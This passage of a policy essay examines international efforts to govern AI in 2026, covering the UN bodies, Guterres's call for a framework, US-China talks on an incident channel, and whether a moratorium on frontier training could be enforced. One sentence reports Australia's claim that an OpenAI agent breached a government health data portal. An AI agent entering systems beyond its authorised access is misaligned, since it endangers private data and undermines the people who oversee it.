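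InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers of the 22-country call for international oversight of AI chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, but neither had signed, nor had Britain or France. The milder wording had therefore not yet brought in the two countries that matter most. It might still help later, since a government that rejects a pause today could accept an inspection system that would make one possible.

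### The UN's dialogue and panel

The UN has created two bodies to help governments cooperate on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all countries, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a shared account of the evidence. In its first report, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

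The panel could help governments agree on what is dangerous, but experts did not settle the disputes over whaling or radioactive waste. Governments that disagree about AI may interpret the same findings differently. Meeting once a year is also slow if developers release a stronger model every few months.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His deadline is almost a year later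 than the one in the red lines call, and he did not ask governments to suspend anything in the meantime.

The United States is the main obstacle to an agreement through the UN. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. China says it wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China risks little by taking that position while American opposition makes a binding agreement unlikely.

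### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. But the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

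InfoCom reported that the planned US-China AI incident channel had no opening date, and that the announcement did not specify which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to report to the other. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a notification system, and one thought the September agreement might be about as much as relations between the two countries allowed.

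In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the work had begun. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared tests would help if the governments later negotiated a pause, because they would need a common way to measure models. But a country could take part in all this while training more powerful models as fast as it could.

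### What is easier and harder for frontier AI

A moratorium on training frontier AI models would have some advantages over earlier moratoria. Driftnet fleets had hundreds of boats on the open ocean, whereas frontier training depends on a few companies and a few chip factories. Governments could track the chips and refuse to sell them to a country that broke the agreement, much as the United States threatened to stop buying fish from driftnetting countries. An initial agreement might need only the United States and China, while ending the whaling moratorium requires a three-quarters vote in a large commission.

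Other countries also have good reason to want restraint, because the harm can cross borders. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia has a much stronger reason to object to such a breach than to facial recognition cameras in Moscow.

An international pause in AI training would be hard to enforce, mainly because the country with the most leverage, the United States, is also a leading developer. The United States could threaten driftnet fleets at little cost to itself, and its salmon fishers wanted the nets gone. A pause in AI training would restrict its own most valuable companies. No other country has comparable power over the American market, so a coalition would have trouble putting enough economic pressure on the United States to make it pause.

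The gains from continuing AI development may also be growing. Each new model can make its developer more money and speed up work on the next one, whereas demand for whale products was falling before the whaling moratorium and simulations had reduced the need for nuclear tests. Compliance is also harder to check for AI. Seismologists can detect a large nuclear explosion from another continent, but inspectors would have to go inside data centres to look for secret training.

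Better inspection would reduce the punishment needed to deter cheating. Suppose a secret training run would be worth $200 billion to a government. The punishment would have to cost that government more than $1 trillion if inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of catching the run, but only more than $250 billion if they had an 80 per cent chance. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent military dominance might risk either punishment.

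If Yudkowsky and Soares persuaded the US and Chinese governments that nobody could control a superintelligence, each could stop trying to build one without waiting for the other. Both governments would still need to watch for a third country or a company that disagreed.
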